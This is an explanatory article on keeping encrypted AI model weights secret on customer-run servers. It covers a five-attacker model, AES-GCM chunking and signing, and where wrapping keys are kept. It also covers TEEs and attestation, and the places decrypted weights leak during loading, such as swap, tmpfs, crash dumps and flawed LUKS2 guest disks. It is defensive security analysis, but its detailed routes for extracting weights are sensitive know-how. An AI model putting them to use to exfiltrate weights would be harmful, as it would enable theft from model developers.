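# Encrypted model weights on a server whose administrator is hostile: what encryption, confidential computing and attestation protect

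## Who holds the weights, and what a hostile administrator can do

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files that can total terabytes. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs) and combines them with the user's input. Developers of the most capable closed models have mostly kept these files on machines they owned or rented, and sold access over the internet. Some now also ship the weights to servers run by customers, in a sealed bundle of encrypted files with a signed list of contents. The developer releases the decryption key only under stated conditions. The files are meant to become readable only inside protected hardware, so that the customer can use the model but nobody on the customer's side, including the server's administrator, can copy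 it.

### What a stolen copy is worth

A copy of the weights works as well as the original, and the developer cannot get it back. The research organisation RAND (2024), which studied how AI companies could guard their weights, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND then estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also escapes any monitoring and restrictions the developer attached to its own service. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

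RAND's report is useful here mainly as history, because it addresses weights on AI companies' own systems. Drawing on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, RAND identified 38 routes to theft in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. It also defined five classes of attacker and five matching security levels. Its urgent recommendations already included confidential computing, which protects data in hardware while a program works on it, though RAND warned that this would be harder to put in place than the rest. RAND also urged companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, whereas delivering weights to customers spreads copies across more systems, which the company may not monitor. RAND found some reassurance in the size of frontier models, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, but the administrator of a customer's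 server may be both the person best placed to notice and the one copying the weights.

### Why developers ship weights anyway

Customers with sensitive records often don't want to send them to someone else's cloud, and heavy users dislike paying by the token. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, gives both reasons in its reference architecture for running proprietary models on machines the customer controls. NVIDIA last updated the document on 1 June 2026, and a companion document covers Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers. The reference architecture compares three arrangements: access through the developer's own online service, which protects the weights; openly published weights run by the customer, which protect the customer's data; and confidential computing, which NVIDIA says protects both.

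It is harder to establish how far this has gone in practice. On its product page, NVIDIA names the voice-AI company Deepgram as a user. It also says that the server maker Dell and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), use confidential computing on its Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and customers' data, but it gives no date and names none of those customers. NVIDIA used the future tense in its account of Dell's May 2026 conference, writing that SpaceXAI "will also bring" its latest models to customers' premises.

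Dell confirms that Grok, SpaceXAI's model, is offered on-premises, but the claim that confidential computing protects its weights rests on NVIDIA's word. In one post on the conference, Dell (2026) lists Grok as available on-premises or in hybrid form. In a second, *Choice Without Compromise*, Dell writes that it and SpaceXAI "are bringing" the platform to customers' sites. Both posts mention confidential computing for Google's Gemini models on Dell servers, but neither mentions it for Grok. Dell's AI servers and software have more than 5,000 customers, according to the announcement reproduced in IT-Online's *Dell closes the gap between AI ambition and outcomes* (2026), but that figure covers every kind of model, so it doesn't show how many such deployments exist.

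NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* treats theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk that model providers face. Most of these customers presumably don't want to steal a model, but it would take only one disloyal employee. The owner can also be a competitor. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, which does not describe how those companies protect their weights there.

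### The layers of a server

The host is the physical server and the operating system that runs directly on it. "Host administrator" means whoever controls that operating system, the hypervisor, the firmware and the storage, and perhaps the physical machine as well. Anyone with the operating system's most privileged account, root on Linux, can install software, read any file and inspect any running program. The hypervisor is software that divides one server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. It allocates their memory, disks and network connections, and on an ordinary server it can read everything inside them. Firmware is software stored on the server's chips. It starts first when the power comes on, sets up the processor and memory, and then starts the operating system.

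A trusted execution environment (TEE) takes away part of that control. The processor isolates a region of memory and encrypts it with keys that it never gives to the host's software. The operating system and hypervisor still control when the program inside runs, but they should see only encrypted data if they read its memory. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential-computing mode that blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the CVM.

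These protections are of little use to a remote developer who cannot check that they are on. Attestation provides that check. The hardware signs a report that identifies it and includes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the code and settings loaded at start-up. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that an NVIDIA GPU signs with a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. A service called the verifier compares the report with approved values, and a key broker releases the decryption key only if the result satisfies the developer's policy. An administrator can still lie to the developer about how the server is set up, but should not be able to make the hardware sign a false report.

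### Five attackers

RAND ranked attackers by their resources. For encrypted weights, it is more useful to sort them by what they can access, because a mediocre administrator of an unprotected server has a better chance of obtaining the weights than a highly skilled thief who has only an encrypted disk.

1. The thief of the stored files has a copy of the disk, a backup or the download, and nothing else. This person can read file sizes and whatever the developer left unencrypted. The weights stay out of reach as long as the key is somewhere else and nobody has left a decrypted copy on the same disk. A thief who can also write to the storage can damage or swap files, which the signed list of contents should expose. There is no protection to switch off, because the encryption does not depend on any machine that the thief controls.

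2. Root on an ordinary host, meaning one without a TEE, has to wait only until the model starts. From then on the decrypted weights and usually the key lie in memory that root can read. Root can also replace the program that runs the model with one that writes the weights to a file, and can switch off the logs and alarms that would record it.

3. An administrator of a TEE server who also controls its hypervisor and boot firmware can read the encrypted disk, the encrypted memory, the network traffic, and the timing and volume of all of it. The list of things this person can change is long: the hypervisor, the firmware and its settings, the virtual devices that the CVM sees, the disk image from which it starts. This administrator can switch off the TEE or the GPU's confidential mode altogether. Doing so should gain nothing, since a server with its protection off fails attestation and never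 receives the key. Sealed weights exist to defeat this attacker, and they fail if some change escapes measurement or if the isolation itself has a flaw.

4. The same administrator, with a short time alone beside the open machine, can also get at the wiring. A small circuit board between processor and memory module, for example, can record or alter what passes between them. Software checks may never register that anyone opened the case. In a cloud company's data centre this takes some arranging, but in the customer's own building the administrator may simply have a key to the room.

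5. An insider at the key service or the hardware vendor need not touch the server. Someone who runs the key service may be able to read the key, add a rogue measurement to the approved list, or switch off the check. A vendor employee with access to signing keys could make false evidence or altered firmware pass as genuine. A stolen decryption key is worthless without the encrypted files, so an insider who takes one also needs the help, or the position, of attacker 1.

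### NVIDIA's trust model

The parties in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* correspond fairly well to these positions. The model provider defines the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key. The platform operator (the host administrator) runs the physical host, rolls out firmware and launches the CVM. The other parties trust it to keep the service available and launch it correctly, but not with weights, keys or decrypted memory. The company that uses the model decides what data goes in and where the answers go, but never gets the weights. A key-release authority keeps the approved measurements and applies the policy. By default it has no administrative rights on the host, so different parties hold the key and the encrypted files. The supplier of the confidential-computing software has to build it correctly and patch it, and holds no production keys unless it also runs the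 key service.

NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* makes the model provider responsible for running the verifier and the key-release service, or for contracting someone to do it. Attacker 5 may therefore work for the model provider. It doesn't list the chip makers among the parties, although every party relies on them.

Under this division of labour, the developer relies on the platform operator, which it distrusts, to install security fixes, because the operator rolls out the firmware. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes version, the operator also controls the GPU mode. The remedy is to refuse the key to any server with outdated firmware, which works only if the release policy lists the acceptable versions and someone keeps the list current.

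NVIDIA claims that the design stops a host administrator from reading the guest's memory and stops an attacker from pulling unencrypted weights off the disk. It also claims that the design protects against standard debugging and administrative tools, and against attempts to extract keys from the places where virtual machines usually store secrets. According to NVIDIA, staff with privileged access to the host, storage or network should not be able to see weights or keys "through normal platform control". That phrase covers the tools that root would ordinarily use, so a working TEE should defeat what attacker 2 does. It does not cover an attacker 3 who rewrites the hypervisor to exploit a flaw in the processor.

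NVIDIA also excludes side channels, in which an observer infers a secret from timing or memory-access patterns. Attacker 3 is well placed to observe these patterns because the host's software shares the processor with the CVM. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks, and therefore attacker 4, as well as a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, which is half of attacker 5.

The threat model also excludes flawed inference code (the program that runs the AI model), and an attacker may not need to be an administrator to exploit it. A request that triggers a bug could get hostile code running inside the CVM, where the weights are readable. Attestation would not help, because it would correctly confirm that the approved program had started, even though that program contains the bug. The last exclusion that concerns the server's operator is denial of service. The operator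 can cut the power or block the network, but this stops the service without exposing the weights. NVIDIA also excludes a malicious disk image from the model provider and an application that logs prompts, but those are dangers to the customer's data.

NVIDIA makes much stronger claims elsewhere. It promises "absolute IP protection from the host" in its overview of the Kubernetes design, and in the conclusion to the virtual-machine blueprint it describes the model as protected from the platform operator. NVIDIA's threat model doesn't support either claim without a qualification, because an operator with the server in its own building can attack it physically. NVIDIA's post on zero-trust AI factories gives examples of risks that the design does not cover, but they include neither side channels nor physical attack.

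NVIDIA's product page also lists a newer option, Confidential Bare-Metal, in which the model's owner operates and verifies dedicated machines on the customer's premises. This should take much of attacker 3's control over software away from the customer's staff, but they could still have physical access to the machines.

### The same hardware in the customer's service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* separates two aims of confidential computing for AI, keeping the user's data secret and keeping the model secret. A sealed bundle is meant to keep the model secret. Model Vault Encrypted, a service from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, uses much the same equipment to protect the user's data: a CVM with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, and an NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode.

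Cohere's *Security Model* describes a design in which the customer's computer encrypts each prompt with keys that originate inside the TEE and that Cohere never receives. The design shuts out the cloud provider and Cohere's own operators and support staff. The customer's software checks the attestation result before it sends any data. With a sealed bundle, the developer checks the attestation result before sending the key, and the customer is among those shut out.

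Cohere is also more explicit about its trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Its list includes the processor and GPU with their firmware, Intel's attestation service, the pipeline that builds the virtual machine, and the customer's own computer. Cohere's part of the code is open source, and outsiders can rebuild it to check that a measurement matches the published source. Some firmware and virtual-device components from the hardware vendor and the cloud platform are closed. Cohere concedes that attestation proves these components are genuine and at a known version, but that outsiders cannot audit them.

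Cohere admits nearly the same gaps as NVIDIA: side channels, attacks that need deep physical access, and the operator's power to stop the service. It also says that the timing and size of requests remain visible. Physical attacks matter less in Cohere's case, because the people who can open the server work for the infrastructure provider, and a successful attack on the running service would expose the prompts that pass through while it lasts. When a server in a customer's data centre holds a sealed bundle, the people who can open the server work for the party that the design has to keep out, and one successful attack would give them the whole model.

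## What an encrypted model bundle protects

Encryption keeps the weights in a bundle secret, and a digital signature shows that they came from the developer and have not been changed since. Without a separate version check, a host administrator can still serve last year's bundle in place of this year's, because the old bundle is also properly encrypted and signed.

### Building the bundle

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 70 GB of weights. The developer generates a random 256-bit number, the data key, and uses it to encrypt the weights with AES-GCM. AES is a standard cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) extends it to longer data by encrypting a running counter and combining the resulting stream of random-looking bytes with the weights. The encrypted data is the same length as the original. GCM also produces a tag, here 16 bytes long,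 that depends on the key and the data. If anyone without the key alters the data, the tag almost certainly won't match, and decryption returns an error instead of the weights. Encryption with such a tag is called authenticated encryption.

The example model is about 1.28 GB too large for a single AES-GCM encryption. Dworkin (2007), *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, the standard that the US standards institute NIST publishes as SP 800-38D, sets the limit at 2^39 − 256 bits, or 68,719,476,704 bytes, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. The counter has only 32 bits, which leaves 2^32 − 2 blocks of 16 bytes for the data. Past that point the counter would repeat, and the same keystream would encrypt two different parts of the weights. Docs.rs' *Struct Gcm*, the documentation of an encryption library, gives the same byte count and the same reason.

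A developer would want much smaller pieces anyway, because a loader must process everything under one tag before it can verify any of it. With chunks of 16 MiB (16,777,216 bytes), it can verify and release the weights one chunk at a time. The example fills 4,172 chunks and leaves about 5.5 MB for a last one. At 16 bytes each, the 4,173 tags add 66,768 bytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the model.

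Short chunks also make forgery, already unlikely, even less likely. Dworkin describes an attack that succeeds with a probability of about n/2^t, where n is the number of 16-byte blocks under one tag and t is the tag length in bits. With a 128-bit tag, the chance per attempt is about 2^−108 for a 16 MiB chunk, which has about 2^20 blocks, compared with 2^−96 for a message of the maximum size. NIST (2024) has decided to revise the standard and drop tags shorter than 96 bits, which would not affect this design because its tags are 128 bits long.

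The easier mistake to make is reusing an initialisation vector (IV), a short public value, usually 12 bytes, that sets where the counter starts. Two chunks encrypted under the same key must never share an IV. If they do, combining the encrypted chunks cancels out the stream and reveals how their contents differ. An attacker can probably also work out the secret value behind the tags and forge new ones. Dworkin calls the rule almost as important as keeping the key secret. If a developer used the chunk numbers as IVs and kept the same data key for the next release, all 4,173 IVs would repeat. A fresh data key for every release avoids this. The library on Docs.rs leaves callers to choose unique IVs, because it has no record of which ones they have used.

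When the weights are split into chunks, someone who can write to the disk could swap chunk 12 with chunk 3,000, along with their IVs and tags, or delete the last hundred, and each remaining chunk would still be genuine. GCM can detect these changes through associated data, an extra input that the tag covers but that stays unencrypted. The developer includes the model's name, its version, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks. The loader supplies the values it expects when decrypting, and decryption fails if a chunk is in the wrong place.

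The developer then hashes the encrypted files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Finally, the developer encrypts, or "wraps", the data key under a wrapping key kept elsewhere. A wrapped 256-bit key takes 60 bytes, including its IV and tag, and can be sent with the bundle. The developer can therefore send the same 70 GB of encrypted files to a hundred customers, with the data key wrapped under a different wrapping key for each. But if the data key leaks from one customer, it can decrypt every customer's copy.

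*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of much of this, built on Safetensors, a common file format for open models. The prototype encrypts each tensor (a single array of weights) under its own data key and wraps all the data keys under one master key. For the largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters in 707 tensors, this added 178 kB to the file and raised the loading time in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, from about 8 seconds to 112. Once loaded, the model ran nearly as fast as without encryption. Decryption was a small part of the delay. It took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds needed to load a tensor of about 300 MiB, and most of the rest was spent copying data, including the decrypted weights, between buffers.

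### What a signature adds

The AES-GCM tags expose changes only when the person making them lacks the data key. The same key creates and checks the tags, so anyone who can decrypt the weights can also encrypt altered ones with valid tags. Creating a signature requires a private key that only the developer holds, and the loader needs only the matching public key to check it.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a manifest that lists every file with its cryptographic hash, and a single signature over the whole list. The signature sits in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model files. To verify a model, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) first checks the signature, then hashes the files again and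 compares the results with the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing everything together because the parts of a model could stop matching if they were signed separately. Someone could, for example, pair the genuine weights of one release with the genuine settings of another. For very large files, CoSAI suggests hashing portions, which suits a bundle made of chunks. The example would need about 134 kB of 32-byte SHA-256 hashes.

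Zhu and colleagues sign the file's header, which contains each tensor's tag but no hash of its data. Dworkin cautions that the function behind the tag is not a cryptographic hash on its own, and someone with the data key can construct different encrypted data that fits the same tag. A signed list of cryptographic hashes makes such a substitution detectable. If the hashes are of the encrypted files, the customer can also check a download without a decryption key.

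A signature lets a downloader confirm where a model came from, but it doesn't make an unencrypted model any harder to read. Since March 2025, according to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalogue. CoSAI counts protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, because a developer that signs all its models can disown a fake released in its name. But a thief who wants to run a stolen model, or sell it under another name, can delete the signature file.

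CoSAI also advises checking a signature straight after the download and again just before loading. On a hostile server, these checks give little assurance if they run under the host's control, since root can replace the checking program with one that approves everything, or change the files between the check and the load. The chunk tags help detect changes made in that interval, because the loader checks them as it decrypts. Protecting against a replaced checking program requires a loader that root cannot alter.

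### An old bundle passes both checks

Last year's bundle still decrypts with last year's key, and its signature is still valid. Dworkin acknowledges that GCM alone does not stop anyone from presenting old data again, and suggests putting a sequence number or timestamp in the associated data. The number helps only if the loader knows which one to expect. If the loader reads the expected number from a file on the host's disk, the administrator can restore an old copy of that file along with the old bundle.

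An administrator might load an old release because its data key has since leaked or its loading software has a known flaw. The customer's users could also get a model with faults the developer has already corrected. To prevent this, a party outside the administrator's control has to keep a record of the latest version. A remote key broker can do this and withhold the key for a withdrawn release, if each release has its own data key. Withholding the key has no effect if someone has already copied it.

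Current signing formats leave this to the developer. Maruseac and colleagues still plan to add the model's version to OMS, and NVIDIA describes it as optional. CryptoTensors has a version field, but it records the file format's version, not the model's.

### What still leaks

GCM preserves length, so the total file size reveals the model's approximate size. A 70 GB bundle suggests 70 billion parameters at 8 bits or 35 billion at 16. The OMS manifest lists file names next to their hashes, so the names are visible too. A developer who signs through Sigstore's transparency log also leaves a permanent public entry, which may be unwelcome before a launch. Signing with an ordinary key or a private Sigstore installation avoids the public entry.

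CryptoTensors leaves the file's header unencrypted so that existing software can find a tensor and load it when needed. The header lists the name, shape and data type of every tensor, which reveal much of the architecture that a thief needs, such as the number of layers and their width. Encrypting the header and storing the weights in equal chunks, regardless of where each tensor begins, would hide this information but break compatibility with existing software.

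CryptoTensors can also encrypt only some of a model's tensors. Zhu and colleagues found that encrypting a random 10 per cent of them added about 5 per cent to the time needed to save a model. They argue that encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts can give strong confidentiality, but their experiment measured only time and memory, not what an attacker could do with the unencrypted tensors. Partial encryption is reasonable for a public model with a few private layers, because the rest is already public, but it would expose most of the weights of a model that is entirely secret.

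### Where to keep the wrapping key

Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the whole file but none of the keys, and leave the protection of the key service out of scope. Their format accepts a master key from a local file, a web address or a key broker, and the level of protection depends on which is used, even though the cryptography is the same.

The simplest place to keep the wrapping key is in a file on the host or in an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Root can read both, then use the key to unwrap the data key and decrypt the chunks as the loader would, without breaking any cryptography. At the decryption speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for a single tensor, decrypting 70 GB would take about 12 seconds, not counting the time to read the disk and copy the data. The format's local policy, a set of conditions that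 the loader checks before it asks for the key, doesn't prevent this, because root can use a loader that skips the check.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent function inside another chip, that can use a key without revealing it. It can also tie a secret to measurements of the software that started the machine, and unwrap it only if those measurements match. A stolen disk is then useless without its TPM, and starting the server from a different system won't unwrap the key. But a TPM is much too slow to decrypt 70 GB, so it has to pass the data key to the loader, which keeps it in ordinary memory. The machine's owner can start the approved system, log in as root and read the key there, or have the TPM unwrap it again. The measurements still match because they record what started, not what root does afterwards.

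A developer could approve only a locked-down system with no root login. This would make it harder for the owner to extract the weights, but the key and the weights would still be unencrypted in the memory of a machine the owner can open. If the system runs in an ordinary virtual machine, even the "TPM" may be a program the administrator controls.

Some processors can seal the bundle's key by encrypting it with a second key, derived from a secret inside the chip and the measurement of the TEE. Other software on the same machine gets a different second key, so root can copy the sealed key but cannot decrypt it unless the TEE has a flaw. The server can also restart without contacting anyone, which is convenient on an isolated network. However, the developer still has to deliver the key to the TEE the first time and again if the processor is replaced, and nobody outside can withhold the key after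 it is delivered. If researchers later break the TEE, a server whose operator never installs the fix can still decrypt the bundle.

A remote key broker keeps the wrapping key off the server until the model starts. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the key goes into the CVM after attestation succeeds. If a server falls behind on updates, the developer can refuse its next key request. However, the broker must be reachable at every start, and its staff may be able to misuse the key. Keeping the key remote does not protect it by itself, because a broker that accepts a password or device number from an ordinary host delivers the key into memory that root can read.

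| Place of the wrapping key | Thief with a copy of the disk | Root on the running host | Can the developer refuse the next start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable on the host | Succeeds if the key is on the disk | Decrypts the bundle | No |
| TPM | Fails | Gets the data key from memory or from the TPM | No |
| Sealed to one processor and TEE | Fails | Fails while the TEE holds | No |
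| Remote broker, ordinary host | Fails without the broker's password | Gets the key from memory | Yes |
| Remote broker, attested TEE | Fails | Fails while the TEE and the broker's checks hold | Yes |

Of the five attackers, encryption alone stops only attacker 1, who steals the stored files, and only if they include neither the wrapping key nor a decrypted copy of the weights. If this thief can also write to the disk, he can replace the bundle with an older one unless something checks the version. Attacker 2, who has root on an ordinary host, gets the weights no matter where the key was kept beforehand. Against attacker 3, the administrator of a TEE server, encryption protects the weights on disk, but their protection after that depends on the TEE. Attacker 4 is in the same position as attacker 1 if he can only remove disks from a server that is switched off, but encrypting the files does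 not stop him from getting the weights from the memory of a running server. Attacker 5 needs only a copy of the bundle if he works for the key service and can read the key. If he works for the hardware vendor, he doesn't have the key and is a danger only once the broker relies on the vendor's signatures to decide who gets it.

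## Where decrypted weights are exposed during loading

Before the GPU can use the example model, a program called the loader has to decrypt its 70 GB of files into plaintext, which anyone can read without a key. The loader may hold only a small piece of plaintext at a time, or it may write out the whole decrypted model for the inference server to read. Plaintext staging is any point on the way to the GPU at which decrypted weights are held in a file, cache or buffer. Some of these copies disappear within a second, while others remain after the server loses power.

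### One load on an ordinary host

On a server without a TEE, a loader that already has the key reads the encrypted files through the page cache, the memory where Linux keeps the contents of recently used files. This copy is still encrypted. The loader then decrypts the files in its own memory and, in the crudest design, writes the result to a temporary file, which puts the plaintext in the page cache too and soon afterwards on the disk. A more careful design writes the file to tmpfs, a file system that keeps its files in memory. In both designs, the inference server reads the file into its own memory and passes the weights to the GPU through pinned buffers, which the operating system keeps at a fixed memory address so that the GPU can copy from them directly.

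According to *Model Management*, in NVIDIA's documentation for its Triton inference server, an operator can delete a model's files once the model has loaded completely, except for the shared libraries that Triton uses to run it. The temporary file therefore needs to exist only while the model loads, but the server needs it again at the next restart, so an operator has a reason to leave it in place.

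Other copies of the weights can appear without anyone asking for them. When memory runs short, Linux moves some of its contents to swap space on disk. If the inference server crashes, the system may save the program's memory in a core dump for debugging, and an operating system crash can produce a dump of the whole machine's memory. If the server runs in an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can take a snapshot that saves all of the virtual machine's memory to a file.

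Many inference programs also convert the weights into a GPU-specific form, often called an engine, and save it to speed up the next start. In a tutorial on running Triton, Microsoft (2026) reserves 100 GB of persistent storage, downloads a model to it and converts the model to engines. This is harmless for a public model, but a developer who did the same with a sealed bundle would leave a second plaintext copy on the disk, and deleting the temporary file would not remove it.

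The numbers in the table's last column refer to the five attackers: (1) someone who steals the stored files, (2) someone with root on an ordinary host, (3) an administrator who controls the hypervisor and firmware, (4) the same administrator with physical access to the open machine, and (5) an insider.

| Place | How long the plaintext lasts | Who can read it on an ordinary host |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary file on disk | Until someone deletes it, and often longer | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
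| File in tmpfs | Until deletion or restart | 2, 3, 4; also 1 if Linux moves it to swap |
| Page cache | Until Linux reuses the memory, or until restart | 2, 3, 4 |
| Swap | Until new data overwrites it, even with the power off | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Inference server's own memory | Seconds, or the whole run if the program keeps its copy | 2, 3, 4 |
| Pinned buffers | Usually seconds, longer if the program keeps them for reuse | 2, 3, 4 |
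| GPU memory | Until the server stops | 2, 3, 4 |
| Crash dump | Until someone deletes it | 1, 2, 3, 4, and anyone who receives it |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Until someone deletes it | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Converted model | Across restarts, until someone deletes it | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Without a TEE, attackers 2, 3 and 4 can read all of these copies. Root can reach even the GPU's memory, through the inference server that controls it. Attacker 5 can't reach any of them without using someone else's access to the machine. So on an ordinary host, where the weights are staged matters only against attacker 1, who gets whatever has been written to disk.

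### Memory-backed files and deleted files

Staging decrypted weights in tmpfs protects them from a thief who copies the disk, provided the plaintext never reaches the disk some other way. Linux can move tmpfs files to swap, so the operator has to turn swap off or, since Linux 6.4, mount the file system with an option that keeps its files out of swap. Encrypting swap under a random key also works against this thief, because the key is lost on restart.

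tmpfs offers no protection from root. A file in tmpfs has a name, an owner and access permissions like any other file, and root can open it regardless of those permissions. A complete model in a tidy directory is, if anything, easier to steal than one spread across a program's memory, because it is already in a format that other software can load.

Deleting the temporary file from a solid-state drive doesn't reliably erase it. The file system normally just marks the space as free. It can also send the drive a TRIM command listing the addresses no longer in use, and many drives then return zeros for reads of those addresses. But the flash cells may hold the old data for much longer, because the drive erases cells in large blocks and its firmware controls when.

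Overwriting the file before deleting it doesn't solve this either. Flash memory can't replace data in place, so the drive writes the new data to empty cells and marks the old ones as stale. Old copies may also end up in spare capacity that the operating system can't address. An ordinary copy of the disk might contain none of this data, but someone who has the drive and can read its chips directly might recover part of the model. A backup that runs while the temporary file exists also keeps a complete copy, which remains after the file is deleted.

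It is better never to write plaintext to the drive. A program can encrypt temporary data under a random key held only in memory, then discard the key, leaving any data that remains in the flash cells unreadable. On an ordinary host, though, root can read that key while the program runs.

### The same load inside a confidential virtual machine

When the same loader runs in a CVM with a GPU in confidential-computing mode, the page cache, tmpfs, the server's own memory and its working buffers all belong to the guest, the operating system inside the CVM. The processor encrypts the memory that holds them, and the GPU protects its own memory. The host's root account has no authority over the guest's root account, so a host administrator can't open a file in the guest's tmpfs. A host that takes a snapshot of the CVM's memory or dumps it after a crash should get only encrypted data.

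The guest can also expose the weights through what it writes out. Its disks are files or devices that belong to the host, so attacker 3 can read anything the guest writes to them without encrypting it first, and so can attacker 1 if he copies the storage. This includes unencrypted swap. Unlike a crash dump made by the host, one written by the guest contains plaintext, and it is saved wherever the guest is configured to send it.

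NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a CVM design that handles these places in different ways. FLARE is NVIDIA's software for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. In this CVM, the temporary directory is a disk in TEE-protected memory, and swap is off. The main file system is on an encrypted disk, and the guest receives the key only after attestation.

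The host can also access five other places: a log of the start-up process, the application's log, a folder of settings, a disk for the customer's data, and any network folder that the customer attaches. NVIDIA exposes the logs so that people can find out why something failed, even after the CVM has shut down, and allows the disk and network folders so that customers can store their own files. But an error report that includes a stretch of memory, or a training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that is saved in the wrong folder, would carry weights out of the CVM. NVIDIA names checkpoints as a possible leak.

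The settings folder may be a bigger risk than the logs, because the host can change it before the CVM starts and so change what the software does. If a setting determined where the server keeps its converted models, an administrator could choose the unencrypted disk. Attestation in this design wouldn't detect the change, because it measures the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the early start-up files, but not the contents of disks. Confidential AI, a company that sells confidential computing services, describes a stricter arrangement in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, in which a container with the approved software but different command-line arguments gets the encrypted weights but no key.

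A file system shared with the host can expose weights before the inference server starts. Kubernetes runs software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. Kata Containers, an open-source project, puts each group of containers in its own virtual machine, but in its standard form the host downloads the container's files and passes them in through a shared file system. Confidential Containers, a project that builds on Kata, downloads and unpacks the files inside the virtual machine instead. Its *Design Overview* rejects the standard arrangement because the host can see everything in the package.

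### When the guest's disk encryption fails

The security company Trail of Bits found eight confidential-computing systems in which encrypting the disk inside the guest did not make a host-owned disk safe for staging, as it should have. All of them used LUKS2, the usual format for encrypted disks on Linux, which stores its settings, including the choice of cipher, in a header on the disk. According to Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), the host could change the header and make the guest "encrypt" its secrets with a null cipher, which leaves them unchanged. An attacker with access to the storage, which attacker 3 has by definition, could then read and alter the data on the disk.

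In dstack, a platform for running containers in TEEs, a malicious host could supply a specially prepared disk that the guest would open without error. The guest then wrote network keys and other secrets to it in a form the attacker could read, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054*, an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* describes a similar flaw in Constellation, which runs Kubernetes in CVMs. There, a disk that the guest had opened might not be encrypted at all. dstack fixed the problem in version 0.5.4 and Constellation in 2.24.0. Trail of Bits reports that the projects it notified had issued fixes before it published.

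None of this exposes a sealed bundle that the guest only reads, because the developer encrypted those files in advance under a different key. The danger is in what the guest writes: staging the decrypted model on such a disk would have exposed all 70 GB to the host, and attestation would still have passed. Staging in tmpfs avoids this particular risk by keeping the decrypted model off the host's disks.

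### NVIDIA's rules for the guest

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* sets out rules meant to prevent these exposures. The developer builds the CVM's disk image with only what the inference service needs. The encrypted weights can be included in that image, kept on encrypted storage or downloaded from a server after start-up. Once decrypted, they must never exist in a form that the host can read. The guest may write them to its own encrypted storage only if the developer's policy allows it.

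This assumes that the guest holds the disk key and that the host can't undermine the encryption, as it could in the eight systems that Trail of Bits examined. It also assumes that the developer knows everywhere the inference server writes data, which can be difficult with software that saves converted models, downloads and crash reports by default.

NVIDIA also requires any readable temporary files to stay in the guest's confidential temporary storage and be cleaned up at shutdown. But the host administrator can prevent the clean-up by cutting the power or killing the virtual machine. This does no harm if the files were in the CVM's memory, because what remains there is encrypted and the processor's key is gone. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which records one tested configuration, specifies the in-memory file system tmpfs for temporary model files.

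The developer needs to encrypt temporary files on disk with a key that disappears along with the CVM. *Beyond Memory Encryption*, by the confidential-computing company Anjuna, describes software that generates a random disk key each time a container starts and keeps the key inside the container. The disk's contents are unreadable even after a forced stop, so this is a better safeguard than a clean-up script, which depends on an orderly shutdown.

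Waiting until shutdown to remove the decrypted files also seems unnecessary, because Triton doesn't need them once it has loaded the model. An inference server may run for weeks, and during that time hostile code that got into the CVM through a bug could find the complete model in one directory. If the files were removed earlier, the code could still try to take the weights from the server's memory or the GPU, but that would be harder.

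The last way decrypted weights could leave is through remote access. NVIDIA disables SSH, the usual tool for logging in to a Linux machine remotely, and all interactive login. The FLARE design also removes every account's administrative rights and the serial console, a text connection that a virtual machine offers to its host. In Kubernetes, an administrator can normally run commands in a container without logging in, so NVIDIA relies on a fixed policy inside the guest to refuse such commands. NVIDIA also permits emergency ("break-glass") access under separate approval. Anyone with that access can probably read the weights, so the developer has to control who approves it.

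The hardware doesn't enforce any of these rules. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* makes the model provider responsible for hardening the guest image, and a processor will measure an image even if its swap is unencrypted. Attestation helps only if someone has checked the image before putting its measurement on the approved list.

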